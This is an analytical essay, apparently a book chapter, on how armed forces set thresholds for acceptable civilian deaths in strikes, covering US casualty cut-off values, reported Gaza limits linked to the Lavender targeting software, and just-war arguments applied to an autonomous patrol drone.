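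Armed forces could correct such errors by comparing their estimates with the deaths that followed. Garlasco said the Pentagon had not done this in more than 20 years. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it was generally impractical to measure how much one estimation tool reduces civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said that predicted and actual harm do differ. Lewis's argument is stronger, because without the comparison nobody can tell whether a threshold of five civilian deaths allows five in practice or fifteen.

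An American strike in Mosul in March 2017 shows how large the error can be. It targeted two snipers on the second floor of a building, but the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Neither the planners nor the general who approved the strike knew that civilians were inside, so no threshold, however low, would have stopped it. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

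### How American commanders acquired a number

Before September 2001, American commanders weighed civilian deaths without a set figure, according to Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel whose account Defense Daily also published. Gersten traces the use of one to the first night of the war in Afghanistan, when he headed the cell that operated the armed Predator drones. A Predator found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, walking to his car with four people. Gersten was sure the four were bodyguards. A lawyer at headquarters in Florida, watching the same pictures, said nobody could prove it and forbade the shot, and Omar drove away.

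Some months later, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, held a conference and decided to set limits on civilian deaths in advance. As Gersten explains it, a general with a limit of six who saw four civilians could go ahead, and the lawyers would have to drop any objections. Gersten disapproves of the idea because he believes commanders should make that judgement themselves. If his account is right, the limits were introduced to end arguments that were delaying strikes, and only later came to be seen as a protection for civilians.

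The limit for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 was 30 civilian deaths per attack. By 2011 officers called such a limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV. Strikes above the value were allowed if senior leaders approved them, as BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* explains. The request could go to the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or the president.

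The value depended on politics and on the target's rank. The Los Angeles Times article reported a value of zero for Afghanistan, where civilian deaths damaged relations with the government, and a higher one for Iraq and Syria. Gersten recalled a value of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

President Obama announced in 2013 that lethal strikes on terrorists would require near-certainty that no civilians would be killed or injured. According to PBS, the White House later said that this standard did not cover the bombing of Iraq and Syria. Even so, the number of civilian deaths accepted for most targets there was zero for much of the campaign against Islamic State. Military Times (2016) reported a higher tolerance for civilian deaths in April 2016, but Defense Daily dates the change to the end of that year.

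The requirement to ask a superior may have restrained commanders less than it appears to. Gersten described waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request a value of 15. Austin told him to do what he thought best, and Gersten said Austin gave the same answer every time. Having to call a superior may still deter officers from asking about doubtful cases, even if the superior never refuses.

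The Pentagon removed the values from its doctrine in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a value of zero was stricter than the law and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Garlasco saw little point in a limit on numbers that nobody could trust. But Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said the values had at least forced officers to discuss how many deaths were acceptable. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to less civilian harm.

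Woods is probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size is hard to know because commanders tend to receive low values in wars where they can wait and high ones in battles for cities, where more civilians would die under any rule. Deptula's point also has some force, since forgoing a strike can lead to deaths elsewhere. But nobody counts those deaths in the estimate either, so his argument is a reason to judge each case more fully, not to prefer a higher number.

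### Four deaths allowed, six forbidden

Suppose the patrol's senior command sets the drone's casualty threshold at five civilian deaths. The drone finds a military truck carrying spare tyres, parked beside a tea stall. It estimates that a strike would kill four civilians, so it attacks. Ten minutes later it finds a truck loaded with rockets that the enemy is about to fire at a crowded town. It estimates that a strike would kill six civilians, so it does not fire.

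Proportionality could well give the opposite result in both cases, because it weighs the harm against the military advantage, while the threshold is based only on the harm. Killing four civilians to destroy a load of tyres is very likely excessive, but killing six might not be if destroying the rockets would save hundreds of lives.

When people run the procedure, they can correct both errors. A commander can refuse to attack the tyre truck even though the estimated civilian deaths are below the threshold, and call a superior about the rockets. The patrol's drone has no radio link and can do neither.

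Commanders could give the drone several thresholds, as Arkin's table did, such as zero civilian deaths for a supply truck and ten for a rocket launcher. That comes closer to the law, but someone has to grade each type of target before the flight. The threshold would still be ten for a launcher that has fired its last rocket and is driving to a repair shop.

Setting a limit on expected deaths also requires deciding what "expected" means. If it means an average, a strike that is certain to kill four civilians has the same estimate as one with a 90% chance of killing nobody and a 10% chance of killing 40, and both pass a threshold of five. A commander might reasonably accept the first for an important target and refuse the second, or the reverse, but a drone that compares only the average with the threshold would treat them the same. An engineer could add a second limit on the worst plausible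 outcome, but would then have to decide how unlikely an outcome must be for the drone to ignore it.

Whether an attack exceeds the threshold also depends on what counts as one strike. A single bomb on two trucks parked together, with eight expected deaths, exceeds it, but two smaller bombs dropped a minute apart, with four expected deaths each, do not.

### Six hundred deaths that no order mentions

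A limit on the civilian deaths expected from each strike does not limit the total across a campaign. If an army carries out 200 strikes and expects three civilian deaths from each, it expects 600 deaths. Because each strike is below the patrol's threshold of five, no officer has to ask a superior about any of them, and no order includes the total.

The total is also easier to predict than the result of any one strike. Suppose that the deaths in each strike typically differ from the estimate by about three, so that many strikes kill nobody and a few kill ten. If these errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the typical error in the total is 3 × √200, or about 42. The army can then be fairly confident that it will kill between about 515 and 685 civilians. A general therefore cannot honestly claim that hundreds of deaths were unforeseeable, even if nobody knew that a particular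 family would die.

Errors in the same direction add up across strikes. If an old census misses one resident in three, the expected toll is actually 4.5 civilian deaths per strike, or 900 over 200 strikes, even though the form for each strike still lists three.

The law applies the proportionality test to each attack separately, so a total of 600 does not make any of the 200 strikes unlawful. But that total is the figure a minister or a parliament would most want to see before the campaign began, and a staff could produce it by multiplying two numbers it already has. A threshold for the whole campaign would oblige someone to calculate it. The drawback is that the 201st strike might be the most important one, but reaching the limit would at least require a senior person to look at the total and decide whether to continue.

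The number of strikes depends on how quickly an army can find targets. When analysts found only a few a month, a limit on civilian deaths per strike also kept the total low, because there were so few strikes. When software proposes thousands of targets, the same limit no longer keeps the total low.

### The limits reported in Gaza

Reports on Israel's campaign in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, describe such a combination of fast target-finding and high thresholds. The best-known software involved, Lavender, is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch explains that Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers reportedly choose the score above which a person can become a target. A human then decides separately whether to attack.

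*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such tools during the war. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks the army let officers adopt its lists without checking the intelligence behind them. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was a man. According to the report, the officers knew that about 10% of the markings were errors.

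Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative whom Lavender had marked, according to the text that Green Social Thought reprinted. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* repeats the magazine's earlier report that the army sometimes authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians for a senior commander.

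The New York Times reported a similar figure in December 2024 after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that immediately after the Hamas attack, the military let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of targets at the risk of killing up to 20 civilians, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024). In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could usually strike only if they expected no civilian deaths. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the findings, they could sometimes risk five deaths and, rarely, ten. The Times also reported that the army often used a crude statistical model to assess the risk to civilians.

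The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of this. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. A longer statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, updated October 2026), says that an analyst must identify each target, an authorised officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In both documents, the IDF insists that officers assess expected harm and military advantage for each strike individually, never by category.

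That last point matters most for proportionality, because a fixed allowance for every junior operative is an assessment by category. The two accounts may still conflict less than they seem to, since the army describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they say they did under pressure in the first weeks. An army can set an upper limit and order an individual assessment below it, and its officers may still treat the limit as permission. Records of the estimates and of the time spent on each target would show how often that happened, but RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the army's systems.

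The army has since acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October, according to Country News, but it maintains that its methods were lawful and has not confirmed the reported figures. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, according to its page on *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. We would expect such strikes if the reported limits were real, but bad estimates could also produce them, and we cannot tell from the death toll how many deaths the planners foresaw.

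In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on an internal army database that listed about 8,900 militants as certainly or probably killed by May of that year. The Gaza Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then, so if the database included every militant the army had killed, 83% of the dead were civilians. The investigators acknowledged that the database omits fighters whom the army couldn't identify by name, which would lower the percentage, and that the ministry's count is probably too low, which would raise it. The army did not dispute the figures in its first reply but called them incorrect three weeks later. In *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data*, an article in the newspaper Israel Hayom, Mohr (2025) alleged five critical flaws in the reports. Even if the percentage is right, it describes the outcome of the whole war and can't establish the threshold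 for any one strike.

The most recent testimony comes from "NAZA", a documentary that opened at the Venice film festival in September 2026 and is named after an Israeli military term for expected civilian deaths. +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), written by the directors, says that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and concludes that the killing of civilians was intentional. One of the directors, Yuval Abraham, told Reuters that the accepted number of civilian deaths could sometimes reach 500 (Balmer, 2026, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*). The army did not immediately comment. Abraham also wrote the Lavender investigation, and the film shares some of its anonymous witnesses with his earlier articles, so it adds more detail than independent confirmation. The New York Times report is stronger corroboration because different journalists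 did the interviews.

If the officers' figures are roughly right, the campaign had the same problem as the 200 strikes on a far larger scale. Allowing fifteen civilian deaths for each of 37,000 marked people would have permitted 555,000, or about a quarter of Gaza's population. The health authorities had counted more than 73,000 deaths in total by September 2026, so the army used only a small part of its alleged allowance. Something other than the limit per strike, such as the supply of bombs or the decisions of individual commanders, must therefore have kept the total down.

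If, as reported, 10% of the people marked were not militants, then about one such strike in ten offered no military advantage to weigh against the neighbours' deaths, and the supposed target was also a civilian. An officer who assesses proportionality properly has to reduce the expected advantage to account for that chance. A fixed allowance of 15 civilian deaths does not account for it, because the limit is the same whether the identification is nearly certain or barely better than a guess.

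### Asking experts for the number

An engineer who has to enter a casualty threshold might ask experts for the right one. The philosopher Daniel Statman, the public policy scholar Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and several colleagues tested whether experts could supply it in *Unreliable protection* (2020), published in the European Journal of International Law. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries specialising in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

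The researchers judged the answers on convergence (whether experts gave similar answers), sensitivity (whether answers changed when a relevant fact changed, such as the value of the target) and robustness (resistance to bias). The academics and the officers did well on sensitivity, but the laypeople did not. Neither group of experts showed reasonable convergence. Americans and non-Americans also differed considerably in how far they agreed among themselves. The Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than the American ones, but that finding predates the Gaza war, and written answers to a scenario are poor evidence of what either army does in battle.

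Experts can do well on sensitivity and still fail to converge. Suppose two legal advisers both think a headquarters is worth ten times as much as a supply truck. One would accept one civilian death for the truck and ten for the headquarters, and the other would accept three and thirty. They agree on which facts matter and by how much, but the second permits three times as many deaths. In effect, each multiplies the target's military value by a coefficient, and according to Sulitzeanu-Kenan, nobody can say what the coefficient should be. The researchers had hoped experts would help them find it.

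Anyone who enters a single number into a machine therefore can't claim that the law or the profession has settled on it. Averaging the experts' answers would not help much, because if the answers are widely spread, most of the experts would reject the average. Software trained on the experts' past decisions would learn a number that depended on which experts its makers had hired and, if the findings hold generally, on whether those experts were American.

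The experts' agreement on relevant facts still suggests that they could help design software that ranks targets or shows a commander which facts matter, while a human remains responsible for the coefficient. But a fixed threshold does not change with the target's value, as the experts' judgements did, and it requires a number they could not agree on. Human Rights Watch makes a similar objection to military AI in general, arguing that statistical outputs cannot replace the qualitative judgements that the law requires.

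Zero is the only limit a command can set without deciding how many civilian deaths destroying a truck is worth. That is a strong reason to choose it for a drone that can't call anyone. But the drone would then spare the rocket truck, and an enemy who knew the limit could park beside civilians for protection. Anyone who sets a higher limit should record the reasons for it, because no outside authority can supply them.

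*In Bello Proportionality*, by three of the study's researchers, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all. It proposes looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges the character of the person who decides. That may help in choosing and training officers, but a drone has no character to judge. Amichai Cohen, an international lawyer at the Israel Democracy Institute, concluded that the focus should instead be on the steps an army takes before an attack and on how it investigates the harm afterwards.

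### The American programme and its dismantling

The United States adopted something close to Cohen's approach. In August 2021 an American missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. The following year the Pentagon adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan. *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (Myers, 2023) reported that by December 2023 it had also issued department-wide orders on civilian harm. The plan did not bring back the casualty thresholds. It assigned about 200 people to map where civilians were before an operation, investigate reports of harm, and use the lessons in training, according to ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026). Critics objected that the law of war already protected civilians and that more scrutiny would make commanders hesitate.

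Most of the programme disappeared in 2025 under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of it had gone, and that a ten-person team at Central Command had shrunk to one person before the war with Iran, when the command refilled a handful of posts. More than a dozen current and former officials said that the administration had also lowered the level of command needed to authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Lowering that level has much the same effect as raising a casualty threshold, because fewer strikes go to a senior officer for approval.

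The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an internal report described in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The centre scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Faster assessments could help, because people rarely compare estimates with results. But an assistant can't make that comparison without records of what happened, and few staff remain to check its work.

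Officials told Turse that the centre's staff may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Turse attributes the strike to the United States and says it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of the naval base next to it, but maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013. If the planners believed it was still part of the base, they would have expected few or no civilian deaths, and the strike could have been allowed even under a limit of zero. Up-to-date maps of where civilians are, which the 2022 plan called for, are a better defence against that kind of error than any limit on deaths.

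The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that excludes its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). In July 2026 members of Congress warned that the cuts to civilian protection might violate the law, according to Rose (2026), *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*. Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and by August it seemed possible that the criticism would bring part of it back, according to Rose and Allam (2026), *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. But in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of an international civilian-protection group it had helped to found, according to Allam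 and Rose (2026), *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

In 2021, Garlasco said American forces no longer needed the casualty thresholds because this kind of work had replaced them. By the end of 2025, the Pentagon had dismissed most of the people who did that work, and its doctrine still contained no numerical casualty threshold.

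## Judging an order that accepts civilian deaths

A general who gives the patrol's drone a casualty threshold of five has decided that destroying some trucks is worth killing a few civilians. The customers at a roadside tea stall have done nothing to lose their right to live. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to kill innocent people as a means to an end, but most people also think some wars are right, even though every modern war kills innocent people. People usually try to reconcile these beliefs by appealing to the intentions of the person giving the order.

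### Deaths intended and deaths foreseen

According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to an end. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the 13th century that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save himself and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. Mangan permits an act with a bad effect only if it meets four conditions:

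1. The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

The standard illustration of the doctrine of double effect compares two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will. A second bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die. The terror bomber's plan depends on those deaths, while the second bomber's plan would work just as well if the civilians were away. Under the doctrine, the terror bomber acts wrongly, but the second bomber may act rightly if the target is important enough.

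The comparison suggests a test for the patrol. Suppose the staff find a smaller warhead that destroys trucks equally well and kills half as many bystanders. A general who wants only to destroy trucks will switch to it at once. A general who hesitates because the deaths also keep villagers off the road is using those deaths. Both generals could have entered the same threshold of five, so nobody can tell a general's intention from the drone's settings.

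Critics of the doctrine point out that a means is hard to distinguish from a side effect. A planner might claim to have intended only the collapse of a building, not the deaths of the people inside. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution. It arises for the patrol too, because the drone destroys moving trucks with drivers in them. A driver who is an enemy soldier is a lawful target anyway, but an engineer who says that the drone "only attacks objects" is describing the attack as narrowly as the planner does.

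Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the plan deliberately involves the victims in something that serves its purpose. The terror bomber's plan does, but a strike on a truck near a tea stall does not involve the customers this way. Quinn's version is less absolute than the Catholic one because it sometimes permits harm to people whom the plan uses, though such harm needs a larger benefit to justify it.

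Experiments by Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a harm intentional when they already disapprove of it, so an army's supporters and its enemies may disagree about whether the deaths from the same strike were a side effect. The warhead test helps here because it depends on what the planners would have done, which records of the options they rejected can show.

Critics also object that most verdicts depend on the fourth condition, which gives little guidance. It provides no measure of a "serious enough" reason, and the duties to warn civilians and to move them away from targets come from other principles. Defenders can accept this, since they never claimed that a good intention is sufficient. Some philosophers, among them T. M. Scanlon, conclude that intentions show how well a person deliberated but not whether the act was permissible. This distinction is useful to legislators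 because a threshold can be too high even if everyone who set it meant well.

### Whose risk comes first

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, thought the doctrine was too lenient on soldiers. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that soldiers must intend not to kill civilians, rather than merely lack the intention to kill them, and must take precautions even at some danger to themselves. The legal philosopher Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, points out that without this requirement a soldier could stay blameless by concentrating on the military target, without changing what he does.

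Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first, which gave any civilians time to come out and any Germans time to shoot him. Luban adds invented numbers. Suppose civilians are certain to die or suffer injury without a warning, and Richards has a 50% chance of injury if he warns a cellar full of Germans. Silence then moves two units of risk onto the civilians for each unit it spares him. But if only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, his risk at each door is 5%, and the ratio is 20 to one. (It is 18 to one if the civilians' risk is also averaged over all the cellars.)

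A soldier who accepts such a ratio is treating civilian lives as worth far less than his own. The size of the risk also matters, and Luban thinks no one should be required to accept an even chance of death or injury. He would rather leave these decisions to the officer who writes the rules of engagement, who has time to think and whose own life is not at stake.

The demand became the subject of a public quarrel after Israel's 2008–09 war in Gaza. Four years earlier, the philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin had argued that soldiers must take risks to protect civilians under their state's effective control, whether or not those civilians are citizens, but need not do so for others. They said that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", often a conscript, and that the state needs a compelling reason to endanger him.

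Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit replied with a series of invented cases in which Hezbollah fighters seize an Israeli kibbutz and the army must retake it. The civilians inside are Israelis in the first case, American Jews who support Israel in the second, foreign protesters who oppose its policies in the third, and Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as shields in the last. Margalit and Walzer think soldiers owe all these people the same care, so an army should fight as if the civilians on the other side were its own citizens. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* criticises this “as-if” thesis.

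Kasher and Yadlin answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the cases missed their point, because a kibbutz in Israel is under Israeli control. They accepted Walzer's demand to bear burdens but said these need not include danger to soldiers. Israel had made more than 150,000 warning telephone calls during the operation. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army that has to fight its way into a place does not control it. They added that warnings were not enough, as Americans had learned in Vietnam, because some people are too old or ill to leave, or have nowhere to go. An army has to find out whether civilians have left, which is usually dangerous.

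In *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, the philosopher McMahan (2010) objects to how Kasher and Yadlin use the state's duty to its soldiers. If a mother sends her son on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even at the expense of bystanders, her duty to look after him gives him no right to hurt them. Similarly, he argues, a state cannot make it permissible to kill foreigners by citing what it owes its own troops.

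Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, put their case more strongly by starting with a soldier who asks why he is being exposed to a danger that the mission does not require. They find "some risk" too vague an answer, since each commander would apply it by personal preference. They imagine a terrorist in a building with civilians. The army could bomb the building, send in infantry, or use an armoured tractor to break down the walls until everyone comes out. Kasher and Yadlin choose the tractor because it spares the civilians without adding to the soldiers' danger.

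Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, replied that Kasher and Yadlin had already accepted more than they admitted, because they endorse proportionality, which sometimes rules out the attack that is safer for soldiers and leaves only a riskier one. He agreed that "some risk" is imprecise but thought it presumptuous for a philosopher in an office to be more exact. He also thought avoiding the deaths of innocent people was a reason a democracy could honestly give its soldiers for taking risks.

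Walzer has the better argument. Much of the other side's appeal comes from confusing protecting people with not killing them. Margalit and Walzer never claimed that a state owes foreigners everything it owes its citizens, such as health care or police protection. Luban agrees that soldiers may take heroic risks for their own people that they would not take for strangers. But the duty to avoid killing people through one's own violence does not depend on their nationality, just as drivers owe foreign pedestrians the same care they owe pedestrians at home. Kasher and Yadlin are still right that soldiers deserve a clear order, and to look for tractors.

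### Why civilians are immune

Both sides of that dispute assume that civilians are specially protected, but philosophers disagree about why. In the traditional view, soldiers on both sides may kill each other whatever they are fighting for, and nobody may target civilians. Seth Lazar's entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this view with international law. Margalit and Walzer base the difference on soldiers' capacity to injure, which civilians lack.

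McMahan rejects the view that people lose their protection from attack simply by being dangerous. A policeman who draws his gun on a murderer is dangerous, but the murderer gains no right to shoot the policeman. McMahan argues that people lose their protection only through what they themselves have done, mainly by helping to pose an unjust threat. Soldiers defending their country against aggression have therefore done nothing to make themselves legitimate targets, while some civilians who contribute significantly to an unjust war may be liable to some harm.

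McMahan argues that a strike can be proportionate only if its goal is worth something, and that an unjust goal has no weight against innocent deaths. The same casualty threshold of five might then be tolerable for an army resisting an invasion but indefensible for the invaders. Critics reply that every army believes its cause is just, so his theory would encourage all of them to kill civilians. McMahan accepts the danger and answers that the law should differ from morality by binding both sides equally and banning attacks on civilians without exception.

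Lazar doubts that this appeal to law saves the theory. If a small contribution is enough to make a person liable, then taxpayers and voters become legitimate targets. If only a serious contribution is enough, many ordinary conscripts are not liable either, and almost no war could be fought rightly. In his book *Sparing Civilians* (2015), he defends civilian immunity on other grounds. Killing a civilian carries a much higher risk of killing someone innocent than killing a soldier does, and taking that risk makes the killing worse. Civilians are also more defenceless. This explanation suits autonomous weapons well, because setting a lower confidence threshold means accepting a higher risk of killing innocent people.

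### Counting consequences, and refusing to

Consequentialists judge an order by its results alone. If two bombers kill the same number of people and shorten the war equally, consequentialists judge them the same. This view is attractive because it counts the people who die when an army holds its fire, such as townspeople killed by a rocket truck that the army chose not to attack. The obvious objection is that it would permit a massacre whenever the benefits outweighed the harm.

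Consequentialists usually reply that officers at war are bad at such calculations, so a flat ban on targeting civilians leads to better results than judging each case. That is a good defence of the ban, but it helps less in setting a threshold for acceptable civilian deaths. To find the threshold with the best results, a consequentialist would need comparisons of expected and actual deaths, which armed forces have seldom kept.

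Walzer allows consequences to override the rights of civilians only in what he calls a supreme emergency, when a nation faces destruction by a murderous regime. He thinks Britain faced one when it bombed German cities early in the Second World War. Christopher Korpela and Michael Saxon, of West Point's robotics research centre, apply the idea to machines. They would remove humans from decisions to kill only if such a regime were about to win with fully autonomous weapons. A reader of their article objected that nations declare their own emergencies and that Britain went on bombing cities after the danger had passed. Even if the exception is sound, it clearly does not cover a patrol looking for trucks.

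Pacifists think all these justifications fail. In *War*, Lazar regards pacifists as the real challenge to just war theory, more so than realists, who deny that morality applies to war at all. Some pacifists grant that a war could be just in principle but hold that every actual war kills too many people who have done nothing to deserve it.

The usual answer to pacifists is that refusing to fight also leaves innocent people to die. A pacifist can reply that killing is worse than letting die, and McMahan, who is not a pacifist, agrees. He concludes that people who defend others may harm bystanders only if the harm they prevent is significantly greater than the harm they cause. Destroying rockets aimed at a crowded town could meet that standard. Destroying a load of tyres could meet it only as part of a larger plan that saves many lives. A general who uses that plan to justify the strike must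 also count everyone the whole plan will kill. Pacifists therefore have a strong case against many orders that armies treat as routine, though they have not shown that every order accepting civilian deaths is wrong.

### When the order is a standing rule

The classic examples concern one bomber and one target. The patrol's threshold is an order about trucks that nobody has seen yet, and an army may apply it hundreds of times. This can seem less serious than bombing a house with people visible at the windows, because nobody knows who the victims will be and each potential victim faces only a small risk.

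A general who sets a rule that accepts civilian deaths has less excuse for them than an officer who approves a single strike, because over hundreds of strikes some deaths are almost certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catholic writers on double effect count the certainty of the bad effect among the things to weigh. The general may not intend the deaths, but can't hope, as the officer can, that no civilians will die.

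A small risk to each person can sometimes justify a rule even when it couldn't justify a single killing. McMahan imagines a government that has imprisoned 100 innocent people and will kill 50 of them at random. Soldiers can prevent this with one attack that will kill five of the prisoners, or with another that will kill five neutral civilians. He argues that they should choose the first because it raises every prisoner's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, which gives all of them reason to want it, including the five who will die. McMahan thinks the benefit to each prisoner should be assessed when the soldiers adopt the plan, since no strategy could be justified if each step had to benefit everyone it endangered.

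An invented district of 10,000 people along the patrol's road illustrates this. Without the patrols, enemy shelling will kill 100 of them. With the patrols, shelling will kill 40 and the drones 20. Each resident's risk falls from 1% to 0.6%, and the general could defend the rule to any of them. If the shells fall on a town across the border instead, the rule still saves 60 people and kills 20, but the district's residents gain nothing, and their risk from the war rises from zero to 0.2%. They are bystanders, and McMahan would require a much stronger justification for killing them. He gives no ratio, so it is unclear whether saving three people for each one killed would be enough.

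A standing rule also requires the general to weigh the extra strikes a higher threshold allows against the extra deaths they cause. Suppose 200 strikes under a threshold of five would kill 600 civilians, an average of three. Under a threshold of two, the army would carry out only 100 of those strikes and kill 150. The other 100 strikes account for 450 deaths, or 4.5 each, but a general who looks only at the average will think they kill three civilians each. Taking the duty to minimise harm seriously means asking whether destroying the last 100 trucks justified killing 450 people, and only the person who sets the threshold is in a position to ask that.

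### When no soldier is at risk

Walzer's demand seems not to apply when an army fights with drones, because no soldier is at risk as Frank Richards was at the cellar door. One might conclude that such an army has fewer obligations to civilians than an army with infantry.

It is more plausible that an army must accept greater risk to a drone than to a soldier in order to spare civilians. The reason for limiting the risks soldiers must take was that their lives matter as much as anyone's, and that reason doesn't apply to a drone. Luban compares the risk an army moves onto civilians with the risk it spares its soldiers. When an army endangers civilians to protect a drone, it spares its soldiers no risk, so the ratio has a zero denominator and no upper limit. Kasher and Yadlin, who disagree with Luban about soldiers, should reach nearly the same answer about drones, since a drone carries no soldier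 who could ask why he must take the risk. The armoured tractor in their own example is a machine that takes risks in place of soldiers in order to spare civilians.

The sacrifices are now money, time and missed targets. Suppose that flying lower gives the patrol's drone a better view and cuts the expected civilian deaths on a mission from two to one, but raises its chance of being shot down from 2% to 20%. If the drone costs $5 million, the army pays an average of $900,000 for each life saved. Most people who believe the demand applies to soldiers at all would think the army should pay. This is a much smaller sacrifice than Richards would make by risking his life.

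An officer could object that losing drones leads to soldiers' deaths as well as financial loss, because more enemy trucks reach the front. McMahan accepts that an army may protect its strength, even if this does some harm to civilians, when a just cause depends on it. The officer's objection is fair when drones are scarce, but the officer then has to show that losing this drone would endanger particular operations, because "force protection" can't mean protecting equipment for its own sake.

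Luban assumed in 2011 that fighting from a distance kills more civilians than fighting at close quarters, and set aside more discriminating drones as science fiction. If drones now identify targets better than a frightened patrol on foot, the army can use them to protect both its soldiers and civilians, and has no excuse for sending the patrol instead. It would still owe civilians the extra care that drones let it take at no risk to its troops.

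### Reasons and dignity

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, and compare it to a sociopath who happens to obey the law. Most people would hesitate to arm such a man. If they fear what he might do in situations the rules do not cover, their worry is about reliability, and testing can in principle reduce that worry. If his indifference to people disturbs them, the comparison fails, because a sociopath is aware of people and does not care about them, whereas a drone has no attitude towards them at all.

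The objection also depends on a disputed view of killing. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, distinguishes theories that start from the killer's state of mind from theories that start from the person killed. If the question is whether the target has lost protection against attack, the machine's lack of reasons makes no difference. The general also had reasons for attacking trucks on this road, although nobody had a reason for attacking this truck now instead of letting it go.

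Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, made a related argument from human dignity. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council and in later work, he wrote that a machine that determines when to use force against people reduces them to objects, because no human considers whether this person has to die and the victim has nobody to appeal to.

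Leveringhaus replies that a human has already decided to attack enemy soldiers, and the machine determines only which of them it hits. Who gets hit in war is often a matter of luck anyway. A soldier who fires a mortar at enemy positions does not know who will die, or why one man will and not his neighbour. NATO's pilots over Kosovo in 1999 flew at 15,000 feet and never saw the people they killed. If autonomous weapons offend dignity, so do many weapons that armies have long accepted.

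Someone who shares Heyns's view could consistently accept that conclusion and condemn the bombing too, but the argument would then be against much of modern war, not specifically against autonomous weapons. If drones would kill five people in a village and infantry would kill 20, the argument also seems to require that 15 more people die so that a human does the killing. Some philosophers will say that dignity should not be traded against numbers, though the villagers might disagree.

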